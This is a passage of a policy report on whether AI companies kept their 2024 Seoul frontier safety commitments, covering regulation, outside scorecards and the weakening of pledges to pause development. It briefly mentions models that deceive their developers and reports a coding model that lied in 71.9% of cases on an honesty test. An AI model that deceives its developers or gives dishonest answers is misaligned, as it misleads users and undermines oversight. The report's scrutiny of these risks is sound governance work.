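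Chinese regulation does not fill the gap either. Developers must register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that these rules mainly target harmful content and security and give less attention to catastrophic risks. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to maintain the kind of safety framework described in the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a risk management framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

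The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence up to 3 June, recorded no published framework for Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. The company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, which several competitors did not, and reviewers described its approach to the gravest risks as deference to government guidance. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He is the only chief executive among the nine companies in the index to have signed it.

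### Mistral

The same index found no framework from Mistral, and the company's activity since then makes this harder to excuse. On 29 October 2026, it released the weights of Mistral Large 4. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called it the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral had said when announcing the preview that the model ranked among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. Most published frameworks treat cybersecurity skill as an ability that could become dangerous.

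For about three weeks before the release, Mistral had cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities attack a version of the model with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking skills, which is in the spirit of Commitment I. But Mistral has not publicly stated what result would have stopped the release. This omission matters more with open weights because their release is permanent. Stock presented that permanence as an advantage to customers, arguing that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

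Mistral would not be excused from publishing a safety framework even if Large 4 were not frontier AI in the sense of the Commitments. The company could reasonably argue that it is not, since the model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. However, Mistral has claimed frontier performance when selling the model.

In an interview in September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate about AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch stressed the need to contain AI agents and said Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. His remarks concern which risks deserve attention and do not explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

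In November, Mistral made another safety promise when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing a French declaration that commits them to shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. Mistral's record on the Seoul deadline lends some support to that objection.

### From pledge to legal duty

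Since 2025, part of the Seoul promise has become law for some companies. The closest match is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, and reduces the risk. The law applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

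The words "comply with" are the important addition, because a company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law in California, whereas under the Seoul text it risked embarrassment. But the statute lets the company choose the thresholds and does not require it to promise to stop. It also mostly covers large American companies that had already published frameworks, and would do little about a small firm such as Inflection. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

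The European route has a wider reach but gives the public less information. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Code of Practice for these providers came out in July 2025. In an introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models it would cover. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this in some other way.

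Signatories to the safety chapter must adopt a safety and security framework with measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which their model has not yet reached. This requirement is firmer than the Seoul wording on thresholds. Signatories must give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

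Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined to sign, and Z.ai has taken no public position. Mistral may therefore have given EU regulators an unpublished framework. If so, it could be meeting its duties under European law without meeting its Seoul commitment to publish one.

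## How outside reviewers judged the follow-through

Four outside organisations have assessed what the signatories did after Seoul. All four relied mainly on documents that the companies chose to publish, which are poor evidence of whether a company kept its promises, though they do show what it promised. The three organisations that scored the companies all ranked Anthropic first and found the companies' thresholds too vague.

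### Grades at the deadline

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. It graded the sixteen original signatories on the quality of their written commitments and, where it had evidence, on how far they had carried them out. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

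ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives a further breakdown of the tracker's results. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This is consistent with METR's count of ten frameworks by the time of the summit (including xAI's draft), if the six that fell short were the original signatories with no framework for severe risks. Meta and xAI were among the ten companies that had not fully met the commitments, although both had published a document.

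The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so even full marks for compliance did not mean much. But it credited several companies with addressing the dangers that safety researchers worry about most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, asked readers to treat the grades as one opinionated view. The count of missed components is easier to check against the Seoul text. Johnston mainly objected to escape clauses. Google wrote in its framework, updated that February, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable". Johnston knew of nothing in the Seoul text that let a company drop its promises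 because rivals were doing worse or keeping them was bad for business, and questioned whether a framework with such conditions fulfilled the commitment at all.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's December 2025 comparison describes the frameworks without grading them. It lists nine elements, records which of the twelve frameworks contain each one, and quotes the relevant passages. Three of the elements bear on the promise to stop. Nine frameworks include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all three. The table shows what METR found in the other six.

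| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

According to METR, only six of the twenty signatories had put in writing the full promise to stop both development and deployment. That count may be generous, because METR records whether a condition is present, not how strong it is. For example, xAI's optional thresholds get the same "yes" as Anthropic's. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's and an earlier Meta framework, and all three companies have since published new versions.

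SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, tried to measure strength as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- risk identification, meaning how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has described yet;
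- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how it turns the risk it will accept into thresholds it can measure;
- risk treatment, meaning its mitigations and how it checks that they work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

SaferAI gives a company 0% on a criterion that the company's framework does not mention and 100% for exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

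Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the gain available from copying competitors is in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. For instance, Anthropic scored 75% for documenting an executive in charge of risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

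Thresholds are a harder problem. Even the best practices combined would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A central part of Commitment II asks companies to set thresholds clear enough that someone could tell when they had been breached.

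A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The Seoul text does not require a chief risk officer or an internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also caution that scoring involves judgement and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. SaferAI had helped G42 draft its framework, which is a reason to treat that company's score with some care. The study does show that most companies kept discretion over major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The Seoul text also uses "as appropriate" repeatedly.

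The percentages predate the 2026 revisions. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The 2026 Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in the same month. The index covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Commitments. It grades them in six domains, including safety frameworks and information sharing, and the information-sharing domain has an indicator for the Seoul Commitments themselves. The institute's staff gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades.

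| Signatory | Entry under the Seoul indicator | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B- |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | C |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C- |
| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | D |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | Not published | D- |
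| Mistral AI | Not published | F |

The middle column, which appears to show whether companies kept their promises, is the weakest evidence in the Index. Anthropic's entry comes from its own survey answer, and Meta's uses the same stock wording. xAI did not answer the survey this time, so its entry must rest on something else. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. Meta's entry is better than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, though reviewers thought less of Meta's framework. Both judgments can be right, because a company that promises less has less to implement.

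The grades also have problems. Z.ai received the same D- as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed in Seoul. Neither has a framework, and reviewers raised both grades slightly because the companies have dedicated safety teams. xAI's D is for its August 2025 framework, but the company had since published a new one, dated 30 December, to comply with California's law (xAI, 2025). The institute took its indicators for this domain and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the two scorecards means less than it would if the two organizations had worked independently.

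The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades, especially on who can stop a model. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind does not make clear which internal body could halt a release against its executives' wishes. xAI's framework names no decision-maker at all, so one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Commitment VI asks companies to assign roles and responsibilities, so these arrangements fall short of what the companies promised as well as of best practice.

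### Three cases that outsiders could check

Companies sometimes publish enough about a model for outsiders to compare their conduct with their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such cases from the Midas Project's monitoring.

xAI is the plainest case. Its August 2025 framework said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts by itself, as coding agents do. Whatever the merits of the exemption, xAI does not really have a threshold if it can exempt the first model that exceeds it.

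In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under its framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework's text.

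Google's case is less certain. That same month it released an update of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had carried out further ones. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the update was already running on 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had access for a week to a frontier model for which Google had published no evaluation. But Google may well have tested it privately, in which case its failure was a lack of transparency.

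The Midas Project campaigns for stronger oversight and chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how often companies follow their rules. They do show that when a dispute over a company's framework arises before a release, the company itself settles it, because nobody else has the authority to.

### The retreat from the promise to stop

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Index's finding is broadly right, but it groups together changes of very different sizes.

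Anthropic's change is the largest. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development, Gallagher reports. By version 3.2, in April, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models.

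The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on "marginal" risk, by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision. This is a real check on who decides, but it doesn't limit their choices. One of the Index's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

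Two senior figures at Anthropic gave reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models did not have the capabilities in question. A model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on, so everyone involved had a motive to conclude that none had. Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

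Karnofsky's point is serious, because a rule that corrupts the measurements it depends on may be worse than a looser rule. But it is at least as good an argument for having someone else do the measuring. Kaplan's reason is that the promise had become too burdensome. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, two months after Seoul, writing that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

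Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. It defines catastrophic harm in numbers, such as more than fifty deaths in one incident, but Gallagher considers it much less detailed than the main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. The law requires Anthropic to follow this framework. The more detailed commitments in the main policy remain voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite them.

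OpenAI's change is smaller and weakens its promise without removing it. Its April 2025 framework still rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development. But OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. It must acknowledge any adjustment publicly, the adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developers'.

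It is harder to say what Google DeepMind has dropped. A reviewer judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in version 3.0. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google still releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That resembles the first half of Commitment IV, on residual risk, but it is not a promise to abandon a model. Google had less to retreat from than Anthropic because it had never promised as much.

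Meta's new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, of April 2026, adds loss of control to the risks it covers. It also widens the critical threshold beyond models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to include cases where continued development "could substantially contribute" to one, so more models could count as critical. But reviewers found that Meta had weakened its commitment to pause when a model reaches that threshold. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, can approve a model, and the board has no power over deployment. Meta also does not disclose its test thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

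As these individual promises weakened, some of the same companies began to speak in favour of a collective one. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these calls depend on many companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others can verify. No company offered to stop first, although each signatory had made its Seoul promise without waiting for the rest.

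### Whether the Commitments allow the change

In their defence, the companies can cite a clause in the text AGORA reproduces that lets approaches evolve if a company publishes the changes and its reasons. Anthropic met much of this condition. It published the new policy, and its senior staff explained their reasons in public.

Still, the narrow reading of that clause, which excludes the promise to stop, is the better one. Tests, thresholds and safeguards are approaches, and their purpose is to carry out that promise. If the clause covered the promise too, the promise would bind a signatory only until its next update. Also, the stated reason for flexibility is that the science is young, which is related to Karnofsky's worry about distorted measurements but not to Kaplan's point about competitors.

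OpenAI could make a better argument. The Commitments let a company base its thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", and nothing in the text clearly forbids defining intolerable risk as the risk a company's model adds to what rivals have already created. But one company's reckless release would then raise the level of danger that every other signatory could accept without breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

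Reviewers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The clause does not excuse those changes, even on its broadest reading, because a signatory that changes its approach must still explain publicly why.
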